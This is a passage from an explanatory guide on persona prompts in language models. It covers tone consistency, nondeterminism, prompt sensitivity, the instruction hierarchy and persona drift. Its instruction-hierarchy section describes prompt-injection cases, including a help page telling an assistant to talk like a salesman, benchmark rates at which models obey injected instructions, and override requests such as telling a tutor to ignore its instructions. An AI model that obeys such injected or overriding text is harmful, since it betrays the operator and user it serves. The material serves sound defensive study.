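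There is less evidence on accuracy. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) found that changing Big Five traits affected results on benchmarks of both general ability and safety. A personality setting can therefore affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with personality.

Some apparent effects of a persona on safety may come from other parts of the prompt. As a control, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B five harmless sample exchanges with no persona, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 3.3 to 2.8 per cent. The change is small, but it shows why researchers who add a persona and sample dialogues together can't attribute the whole result to the persona. Operators can avoid this problem by testing their own questions with and without the persona text, keeping everything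 else the same.

### Prompting compared with activation steering and fine-tuning

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also use activation steering or fine-tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with prompting on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The task was to work one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

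Prompting averaged 0.894. Three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741, and the best form of activation steering scored 0.543. Steering with the difference between two average activations, the basic method behind persona vectors, scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, scored 0.165.

Prompting beat the best kind of fine-tuning only on the larger version of the model, which has 9 billion parameters, where it scored 1.07 against 0.77. On the version with 2 billion parameters, both scored about 0.71. A more capable model makes better use of a written description, so prompting's advantage may be greater on today's much larger models. However, fine-tuning had only 72 positive examples per concept, and mentioning a concept such as a bridge is different from maintaining a character.

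Later work on activation steering has narrowed the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the poor result for sparse autoencoders and reports that they can beat simple baselines. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains activation steering to imitate the effect of a successful prompt, which in practice treats prompting as the standard to match.

Fine-tuning does better when a persona has to survive attempts to remove it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on whole characters. They trained three small open models on 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one. Each persona began as a prompt to a larger model, which read about ten first-person statements, such as a willingness to tease gently, and answered questions in character. Training taught the small model to prefer these answers to its own default ones. The small model then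 wrote 12,000 reflections on its character and conversations with itself, which became further training data.

To test how deep the personas went, Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as a request to ignore any role-play and answer naturally, then had a classifier try to identify the persona from the reply. Prompted personas often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Activation steering did much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and trained characters did best on average. The test measures persistence rather than quality, since a prompted model that drops its persona when a user asks is following an instruction. That may be a failure in a companion app or a game character, but it may be what the operator of a support assistant wants.

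Another language model also judged the trained characters more coherent than the prompted ones, in 89 per cent of comparisons for Llama, 93 per cent for Qwen and 57 per cent for Gemma. Prompted replies tended to exaggerate the character. But the judge was the same model that had written the original training answers, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own.

Training has side effects too. Maiya and colleagues conclude that only their deliberately malicious persona noticeably reduced ability. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to about 48 per cent with both of the benign personas they tested. They didn't run the same benchmarks on prompted personas, so the results don't show whether training or prompting reduces accuracy more.

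Fine-tuning is also worth considering for personas that conflict with the default. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), who used real tutoring dialogues to test simulated students. Prompting did poorly on their measures of language, behaviour and understanding. Fine-tuning did better but was still limited.

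The Bayesian account suggests this is because a prompt has to outweigh the default's high prior, whereas fine-tuning can raise the new character's prior. A trained character should then better withstand text in the default's voice. Maiya and colleagues tested this by giving their trained models a reply written by the original, untrained model and asking them to "Tell me more". The full training method kept the next reply in character more reliably than the first stage of training alone, with classifier scores of 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1 compared with 0.66 to 0.84.

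## Why can a persona prompt be repeatable and yet break after a small edit?

Calling a persona prompt repeatable could mean that the application inserts the same text every time, that the same input always gets the same reply, or that similar inputs get similar replies. The application inserts the same text every time because its template is ordinary code that copies stored text into each request. The same input always gets the same reply only under conditions that many public services don't meet. Similar inputs often get different replies, so a persona that has worked for months can change when someone tidies up the prompt.

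Inserting persona text guarantees little about how a model will respond. For example, an output style in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is a stored set of instructions on role, tone and format that applies to every response in a session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a style guides Claude but can't ensure that it always or never does a particular thing. The model also receives the same persona text for any two Larkfield customers but almost never the same full input, because their messages and saved preferences differ.

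### How software picks the next token

Engineers call a model's score for a possible next token a logit. Before turning the logits into probabilities, software divides them by a setting called the temperature, T:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i. In sampling, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

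Suppose Larkfield lifts its ban on greetings. The two most likely openings are now "Hello", with a logit of 2.10, and "Hey", with 2.05, and all others are too unlikely to matter. Someone then edits another line of the prompt, which happens to raise the logit of "Hey" by 0.1.

| Prompt | "Hello" | "Hey" | Greedy choice | Chance of "Hello" at T = 1 | Chance of "Hello" at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
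| Original | 2.10 | 2.05 | Hello | 51% | 62% |
| Edited | 2.10 | 2.15 | Hey | 49% | 38% |

With greedy decoding, every reply starts with "Hello" before the edit and "Hey" after it. At temperature 1, the same edit has almost no visible effect, and Larkfield would need more than 6,000 replies from each version to detect it reliably in a standard statistical test. Lowering the temperature makes replies to a fixed prompt more repeatable but near ties more sensitive to edits. If "Hello" had led by 5 instead of 0.05, the edit would have made no visible difference at any of these settings.

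Sampling can be repeatable too, because the random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed only removes the randomness of sampling, and that the logits can still vary between runs.

Some operators can no longer choose greedy decoding, because Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that set the temperature to anything but its default. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026.

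### How one token redirects a reply

A different greeting matters mainly because it influences the words that follow. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that replacing a single token with a likely alternative can significantly change everything after it. An obvious example is a story that could continue with either "hotel" or "spaceship". To find less obvious forks, the method samples many continuations from the alternatives at each point in a text and looks for points where the mix of outcomes shifts.

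The Bayesian account suggests why a greeting could determine which persona the rest of the reply follows. In the earlier example, Larkfield's system prompt put the odds at 11:1 that the formal character was speaking instead of the default one. Suppose the default character is ten times as likely as the formal one to open with "Hey". Once "Hey" is in the context, the odds fall to 1.1:1, and the formal character's probability drops from 92 to 52 per cent. The next sentence is then much more likely to be chatty, which lowers the odds again. This may be why Anthropic used to recommend starting the reply with the character's name.

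### Why temperature 0 still gives different replies

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) involves no chance, so the same input should give the same reply. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported a test of this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Running "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Since 992 replies still agreed at that point, most of the variation must have arisen later.

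The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 after each step and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

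The order changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches. Its graphics processors run routines called kernels, which split up long sums differently depending on the batch's size, to keep all the hardware busy. The reply to a Larkfield customer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though no text passes between them. Caching can have a similar effect because it changes which tokens the server processes together.

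Processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order only partly explain why reruns differ, although many engineers had blamed them. Thinking Machines Lab showed this by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same hardware, with results that matched to the last bit. A model's calculations rarely include a step that depends on which processor finishes first, but there are exceptions. On one type of Nvidia machine, *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) found that an immediate rerun matched exactly at only 30 per cent of token positions. The cause was one library's attention routine, and switching it off made the reruns identical.

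Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

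Later work has made this much faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a deterministic mode based on these kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that under SGLang's standard settings, a change in server load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. The deterministic modes of SGLang and a rival program took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also uses batch-invariant kernels in training and serving, with little overhead according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Providers can therefore make replies identical if they want to, though a change of hardware, software or model version can still alter them.

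For most personas, this variation matters less than it might seem, because wordings such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" have the same tone. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats rounding differences as small shifts in token probabilities, which can also affect sampling above temperature 0. But a shift of 0.001 in one of the two greeting logits would change the chance of "Hello" by only about 0.025 percentage points. The effect can be greater when a model reasons at length, because a long text has more points where it can diverge. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), changing the hardware and batch size under greedy decoding altered accuracy by up to 9 per cent and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens.

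### What small edits do to accuracy

Batch-invariant kernels don't protect a persona from prompt edits. If an edit changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, the server will repeat the new reply as reliably as it repeated the old one.

Most research on small edits measures whether answers are correct. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the spacing, punctuation, capital letters and list numbering of prompts for 53 tasks. With Llama 2 13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. In a task that involved classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent. These are extremes, but the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was still 7.5 points.

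Making small edits one after another didn't reliably improve a format either. When Sclar and colleagues made two small edits in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. The model's activations did reflect the format, though. A simple classifier using the activations just before the first token of the answer identified which of ten formats the prompt had used at least 98 per cent of the time.

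Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording came from the scoring. Researchers often compared the probabilities of fixed answer options or searched the reply for an exact string, so they could mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and used another language model to judge whether each answer was right. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates under the old scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under that scoring and half a point with the judge.

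That result is about averages, which can hide changes in individual answers. When people checked a sample of the replies, they found that for 27 per cent of questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found the same pattern in four models. On average, 54 per cent of the variability on individual examples came from how a phrasing interacted with a particular example, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. An edit to a persona prompt can likewise improve the reply to one customer and spoil the reply to another while barely changing the average.

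Newer models seem less fragile on average. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on those science questions had a standard deviation of about half a point across templates. Newer models also need less careful prompting than GPT-3 did, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), but they can still react to changes in phrasing, turn structure and the requested output format. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. The order of the examples can also matter, though less for models that read hundreds of them. These effects are relevant to operators who define a character through sample dialogues.

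Using a larger model doesn't by itself prevent small edits from breaking a prompt. Sadrieh cites earlier work on Llama 2 chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter model (0.156) than for the 7-billion-parameter one (0.133). Size may also affect which part of a prompt a model is more sensitive to. In two model families that *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) examined, larger models were more sensitive to edits in the first half of a prompt and smaller ones to edits in the second half.

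Training on several phrasings of each instruction helps, but the phrasings partly conflict. For 57 per cent of the weights that Sadrieh trained, at least two phrasings pushed the weight in opposite directions. Resolving these conflicts during training nearly halved the variation on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models.

### What small edits do to tone and persona

A persona can break while every answer stays correct. A judge that checks only correctness, like the one in the study by Hua and colleagues, would pass a Larkfield reply with three exclamation marks. Fewer studies measure manner or character, and their results range from almost no effect to a large one.

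The smallest effect comes from *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), which gave the characters in a simulated crowd either a neurotic or a stable personality and recorded how positive or negative their reactions were. The two personalities' scores differed by 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the event. Rewriting the prompt in plainer or more formal language changed the scores by at most 0.06, while deleting the personality text removed almost all of the difference between the personalities. But the output was a number, so the experiment couldn't detect changes in how the characters spoke.

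Rewording had a larger effect in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), where models played the human participants in past experiments. The rewrites kept the same information but changed the layout, the task instructions and the phrase "You are participating", which became "Imagine you are a person" or "You have been recruited". The models' scores varied by 1.3 to 13.3 points across the three versions. They varied by 3.2 to 24.4 points across four designs for the simulated participant, which differed in more than wording. In three of the four comparisons, rewording alone had at least about half the effect of changing the design.

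*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reports a result between these two. It compared the personal advice that two models gave under the persona "You are a native speaker" of one of 12 languages with advice they wrote in that language. The persona's advice was less emotionally expressive and less socially attuned. When the researchers reworded the persona line, the main differences kept the same direction, but one of the new wordings weakened both of these effects. An operator who rewords a persona line may keep its general direction but lose some of its warmth or reserve.

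The form of a persona description can matter as much as its wording. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models described themselves as members of various social groups. They used the fewest words that mark a group as different when the prompt suggested the group through a name, or set up the role as an interview, instead of stating the group outright. *PersonaFactory* (2026) presented the same personas in several text formats, and the register of the assistant's replies changed more with richer formats, with no loss of quality. Layout wasn't the only difference between the formats, because one had no place for some of the style settings.

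Choices seem steadier than tone. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Rewording 262 of these questions produced no statistically reliable change in the models' priorities. The experiment used only rewrites that two judges had approved, and it changed the user's question instead of a persona prompt.

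Personality questionnaires are a poor way to check for such changes. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores fluctuate when the items are reworded, while people's scores stay stable. A different score after an edit to the persona prompt could therefore come from the questionnaire's wording as much as from a change in the persona.

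A small edit can also change what a prompt means. Deleting "not" from Larkfield's "Do not use greetings" reverses the instruction, so a chatbot whose persona changes after that edit is following its prompt. The same may be true when a line changes in a live product's prompt. The harder cases are edits that keep the meaning but still change the chatbot's manner.

### Identical words and a stable style

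Most operators need a consistent style across replies, though the words can vary. The technology broadcaster TWiT tested this informally in October 2026 (*Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic*, 2026). The presenter asked GPT-6, in five fresh chats with personalization off, for a short text cancelling dinner with a friend. Three replies used the phrase "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two were identical to each other and used a different phrase. All five apologized, and none gave a reason or suggested a new day. After the presenter added details and two examples of a clipped, casual style, all three new replies adopted that style, and again two were identical. Eight replies are too few to prove anything, but in this test the style stayed steady under each prompt while the wording varied.

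Larger samples also suggest that a model's default style can stay the same when the input changes. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a model drafted texts such as apology letters from each participant's notes. Drafts based on one person's notes were no more alike in style than drafts based on different people's notes. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared the style of texts by many models on a single topic, health misinformation, and found that some models wrote in a narrow, consistent style while others varied much more.

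Larkfield should therefore test an edited prompt by sending the same few hundred customer questions several times with each version, then comparing how often the replies break the three-sentence limit, use an exclamation mark or slip into informal English. Checking whether the new replies match the old ones word for word would flag hundreds of harmless differences, some of them caused only by server load. The results also need checking question by question, since the average failure rate can stay the same even if the edited prompt fails with the customer who writes "hi!".

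## Whose instructions win when the operator, the user and a document ask for different tones?

Larkfield's system prompt requires formal English. Suppose the customer asks how to resend the corrected invoice and adds "drop the formal stuff, just use slang". To find the steps, the assistant opens a reseller's help page, which also contains an instruction for AI assistants to talk like a salesman. The model's context now contains three instructions about tone, each from a different party.

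Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules, the reply should explain the steps in formal English. Larkfield can set the tone, and the customer can change it only where Larkfield has left it open. The help page can't change it unless Larkfield or the customer asks the assistant to follow the page.

### Who may set the tone

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root (fixed rules that nobody can override), system (rules set by OpenAI), developer (OpenAI's term for the operator), user and guideline. Guidelines are defaults that even an indirect cue can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Tool outputs, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier replies have no authority.

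The model should drop an instruction if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one or if a later message at the same level replaces it. It should still follow the rest of the message, so it gives Larkfield's customer the steps without the slang. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a maths tutor to give only hints, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should offer to work through the problem with the student and give the first hint.

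The operator's intention matters as well as the wording of its prompt. OpenAI expects an assistant for a recipe app to turn down a question about sports news even if the prompt doesn't forbid the subject. By the same reasoning, Larkfield's ban on greetings, emoji and exclamation marks would be a reason to avoid slang even without the sentence about formal English.

OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". The main change for tone is that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. This gives users more influence where the operator has set no tone, but it does not reduce Larkfield's influence.

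Some defaults are harder to override than style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it should not infer that wish from what it thinks someone wants to hear. If the operator sets no tone, a customer who writes in slang might therefore get a more relaxed reply without asking for one, but shouldn't get a more flattering answer if they have the VAT rate wrong.

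The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 leads to the same result. It lets operators give Claude a persona and restrict what users can change. Within those limits, users can ask for crude language or blunter feedback, for example. Claude should treat instructions in a shared document as information about the document, not as commands.

In practice, a text's authority depends on where the application puts it, which may not match who wrote it. Larkfield's application places the customer's saved preferences in the system slot, after the company's instructions. If one of those preferences were "use slang", a literal reading of OpenAI's rules would give it the same rank as the company's demand for formal English, and the later message would win. Larkfield could avoid this by putting saved preferences in the user's turn or by stating which text takes priority.

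### A permitted change of tone or a failure?

The same casual reply can be right or wrong depending on the system prompt and on what the customer asked for.

| Larkfield's prompt on tone | What happens | Tone of a correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Write formal English | The customer asks for slang | Formal |
| Write formal English unless the customer prefers another style | The customer asks for slang | Slang |
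| Nothing | The customer asks for slang | Slang |
| Nothing | The customer writes in slang but makes no request | Default, perhaps more relaxed |
| Nothing | A help page contains an instruction to talk like a salesman | Default |
| Nothing | The customer asks for a reply in the style of the help page | The style of the page |

Slang that the customer requested and Larkfield allowed does not count as persona drift. Anyone who counts casual replies in transcripts without checking the system prompt and the customer's messages will overcount drift. The model's replies can also come to match a user's style over many turns without any request, and these cases are harder to classify.

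The last row of the table shows that a document can influence tone if someone with authority allows it to. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives a similar example with an email that requests project details. If the user asks for a summary of new emails, the assistant should only report the request. If the user tells it to respond to new emails, the request becomes an implied instruction, but the operator's ban on sharing those details still applies.

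### How models learn the order

The trained order of priority is called the instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) introduced a way to train it and applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In some training examples, instructions at different levels were compatible, such as a system prompt that requires Spanish and a user request for a poem, and the model learned to follow both. In others, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

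Much of the early work dealt with attacks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, turned to harmless conflicts, such as a system prompt that requires JSON, a structured format for software, and a user who wants plain text. They took requests from an existing dataset and had a language model write compatible and conflicting instructions around them. Each example came with an accepted reply, which followed the higher-ranking instruction, and a rejected one, which followed the lower. The main part of their training loss is

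$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{s_w-s_l}{\tau}\right)$$

Here s_w and s_l are the average log probabilities per token that the model gives to the accepted and rejected replies, τ is a scaling constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If s_w and s_l are equal, the loss is about 0.69. If s_w exceeds s_l by 2τ, the loss falls to about 0.13. For Larkfield, the accepted reply would explain the steps in formal English and the rejected one in slang. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which makes the formal reply more likely than the slangy one.

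Yang and colleagues used a separate program that weights each instruction by its rank and keeps the set with the highest total weight in which no two instructions contradict each other. If the weights were, for example, 100 for the operator, 10 for the user and 1 for the document, the program would keep the operator's request for formal English over the user's request for slang. But it might also keep the document's instruction to talk like a salesman, because a sales pitch can be written in formal English. OpenAI's rule is stricter because text in a tool output has no authority, even when it doesn't conflict with other instructions.

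A model that has learned this order still processes all the text in the same way, including the role markers. The application sets these markers, so a customer can't normally promote a message to the system level by typing a label. The attention formula includes a mask that hides later text, but no term that favours text after a system marker. Any priority for that text depends on weights that training has adjusted to respond to the markers. Other text can therefore outweigh a role marker, so it doesn't enforce priority the way a computer's permission settings stop one user from opening another's files.

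### When the user contradicts the system prompt

In *Control Illusion* (2026), Geng, Li and colleagues tested six models of the GPT-4o generation with simple conflicts over format, such as a system message that required one language and a user message that required another. Putting the instructions in separate system and user messages didn't produce a reliable order of priority. The models often favoured one kind of requirement over another, regardless of which message contained it. Presenting an instruction as coming from an authority or an expert, or as the majority view, influenced them more than the system and user roles did. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn this deference in pre-training, which may affect them more strongly than the later training on roles.

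Later models do better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the security company HiddenLayer, built *IH-BENCHMARK* to measure which instruction a model follows when two conflict. They ran 2,323 scenarios five times on each of 32 model configurations. In 499 scenarios, the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, and the model passes if it follows the system prompt. In the other 1,824, the output of a tool, such as an email or a web page, contains an instruction, and the model passes if it doesn't follow it. A program checks most of the answers, and another language model helps where the meaning matters.

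The models passed 84.6 per cent of the conflicts with users and 69.6 per cent of those with tool outputs, on average. These are the scores for the category closest to tone, which covers language, wording and layout:

| Model | Kept to the system prompt's format against the user | Ignored format instructions in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98.2% | 52.8% |
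| GPT 5.4 | 97.9% | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| GLM 5 | 82.3% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 62.0% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The tested models passed 96.6 per cent of the control scenarios, in which the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, so their failures when the two conflicted were mostly not due to a lack of ability. They followed the operator's rules on topics and opinions 93.8 per cent of the time on average, more often than its rules on format.

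The models handled indirect conflicts slightly worse than direct ones, passing 83.1 per cent and 85.8 per cent respectively. If the system prompt bans the word "example", a user can create a direct conflict by asking the model to say it, or an indirect one by innocently asking for "a couple of examples". Larkfield's customer might likewise ask for a funny message to send to the client without mentioning slang.

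The wording of the operator's rule made more difference. McCauley and colleagues tested several versions of the system prompt on 99 scenarios. Models followed a plain rule 78.3 per cent of the time, and adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it raised this to 93.2 per cent. The score fell to 85.0 per cent when the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal, but models then had to use the scripted words as well as obey the rule. Larkfield could add "Keep to formal English even if the customer asks for another style", but scripting the refusal too would add another requirement that the model could fail to meet.

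### Where the model goes wrong

McCauley and colleagues used only one user message per scenario, whereas a real request for slang may come after a long exchange. Kariyappa and Suh tested this by inserting up to eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. Their 541 rule-following examples at each length concerned such things as capital letters, quotation marks and the number of bullet points. They also read the reasoning that three models wrote before answering and sorted the failures by the first step that went wrong:

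- In an identification failure, the reasoning leaves out or misstates a relevant instruction.
- In a resolution failure, it mentions the instructions but picks the wrong one.
- In a realization failure, it reaches the right decision and the reply breaks the rule anyway.

Failures generally became more common as the distance grew, and their causes changed. With no exchanges in between, Qwen3.6-35B mostly picked the wrong instruction. At greater distances, its reasoning more often omitted the system prompt's rule. In conflicts over safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often failed at the last step. This diagnosis relies on the models' written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh treat as evidence of what the model computed but not as a complete record.

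One of their tests is similar to the Larkfield case. The system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user then asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English in 61.7 per cent of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. But when the researchers asked it directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, or whether the French reply broke them, it was almost always right. The model could therefore still use the rule to recognize the conflict, even when it didn't follow the rule in its reply.

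The same model had one of the best format scores on IH-Benchmark for conflicts with users. A high score on single messages is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a request that comes late in a chat. The French test was a deliberately simple demonstration, though, and Gemma broke far fewer rules in the broader set of examples. The test also doesn't measure whether a persona fades on its own, because the user explicitly asked for the change.

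### When a document contains the instruction

If the assistant starts talking like a salesman because of the line on the reseller's page, Larkfield has a case of prompt injection. McCauley and colleagues found that models resist harmful actions better than changes to their manner, although most discussion of prompt injection concerns theft or sabotage. On average, the models obeyed an instruction to close other customers' support tickets 6 per cent of the time, but obeyed instructions to change the language of the reply 54 per cent of the time. The figures for instructions to use emoji, capital letters or added disclaimers were similar to those for language.

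One likely reason is that a request for French or emoji looks harmless, whereas providers train their models specifically to refuse dangerous actions. McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that this training may have affected some of their scores. The instruction hierarchy applies equally to harmless and dangerous instructions, so a model that ignores only the dangerous ones has learned to avoid harm more thoroughly than it has learned the hierarchy.

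When a reply adopted an injected instruction, it also tended to adopt it fully. Among replies graded by a language model, 32 per cent adopted the instruction fully and only 5 per cent partially. A customer would therefore be more likely to see an obvious change than a slight one. In a sample of 10,000 replies that resisted the injection, 79 per cent still completed the user's task fully and another 17 per cent did so substantially.

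None of these scenarios tested a salesman's voice, and a change of register may be harder to detect than a change of language. A document can also affect a chatbot's tone without containing instructions, as when xAI's Grok imitated the posts it was answering.

Operators can warn the model in the system prompt not to trust tool outputs. Across all categories, a detailed warning raised the average score from 63.4 to 76.2 per cent, but the benefit varied by model. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both passed about 31 per cent of the scenarios without a warning. With the detailed warning, Grok reached 88.9 per cent and Nova only 35.2. Larkfield would need to test such a warning on its own model before relying on it, using help pages with a harmless instruction about tone added.

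## Does a prompted persona fade over a long conversation?

In Kariyappa and Suh's French test, the user asked for the change of language, but a prompted persona can also fade when nobody asks for a change. This could happen while Larkfield's customer works through a year of invoices, one question at a time, without ever mentioning style. In most published tests of long conversations, the replies move towards the model's default persona, sometimes within ten rounds (a round is one user message and its reply). The speed depends on the model, the persona and the subject of the conversation.

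### How researchers measure fading

Researchers test whether a persona fades by asking the same probe question at different points in a conversation. Comparing the first reply with the fiftieth is a poor test, because they answer different questions. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) first record a whole conversation. They then return to each round, replace the user's message with the probe and have the model answer it with the earlier rounds in its context. They leave the answer out of the recorded conversation so that one probe can't influence the next.

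One of their system prompts is "Always reply in French", and a probe for it is "What do you do in London as a tourist?" A few lines of code pass the answer to a language detector and return the probability that it is French, from 0 to 1. This takes almost no compute and gives the same answer the same score every time, but it works only for features that a program can recognize. A French-speaking persona that was also meant to be witty could stop being witty and still score 1.

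For a character's manner, researchers usually have another language model grade the replies. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for simulating conversations between a client and an adviser, compare the client's answers with its own earlier ones. They ask the simulated client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation starts, and ask again as it goes on. An embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, processes both answers. Drift at turn t is then

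$$\text{Drift}^{(t)}=1-\cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\,E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

where A⁽⁰⁾ is the answer before the conversation, A⁽ᵗ⁾ is the answer at turn t and E is the embedding. Two answers with the same embedding give a drift of 0, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.1. The formula registers any change of meaning, including a reasonable one. An anxious client who receives good advice and calms down will appear to have drifted.

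The formula also doesn't measure the direction of change, so it can't distinguish a persona that is fading into the default from one that is changing in some other way. Telling them apart requires a second run of the same conversation without the persona text. If the two sets of replies become more alike as the conversation goes on, the persona is fading.

### Chatbots talking to each other

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts in five categories: characters, languages, answer formats, facts to remember and ways of answering multiple-choice questions. They gave two copies of a model different prompts and let them talk for eight rounds, with one copy playing the user. Across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA-2-70B-chat gradually stopped following its own prompt. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, although it had seen only the partner's messages. For example,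 a model told to reply in French might use less French and become more cheerful if its partner was told to respond "with lots of joy". GPT-3.5 Turbo followed its prompt better, but its score for doing so still fell by 10 per cent.

Some of the probes made the persona harder to maintain. One asked the joyful persona about its most disappointing experience. Li and colleagues suspected that the model's declining attention to the system prompt caused the drift.

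Some of the tendency to copy the partner may come from the experimental setup. Luo and Laban looked for "echoing", in which one model takes over the other's role, as when a client who came for advice starts giving it. With the history in the usual format, human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 per cent of conversations, depending on the pair of models. When Luo and Laban relabelled every earlier message as either the reading model's own or its partner's, the annotators found no echoing.

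Relabelling also reduced drift, but by much less. For answers about emotions, the reduction was 0.031 to 0.042 on the scale above, depending on the model. Confusion about who said what therefore explains role swapping better than it explains gradual change. A commercial chatbot is less exposed to this confusion, because a person writes the user's messages and the labels match the speakers. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also reports that models left to talk to each other tend to settle into patterns of their own. Two-chatbot experiments show that a persona can fade in eight rounds, but for these two reasons they are a poor guide to how fast it fades with a human user.

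### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

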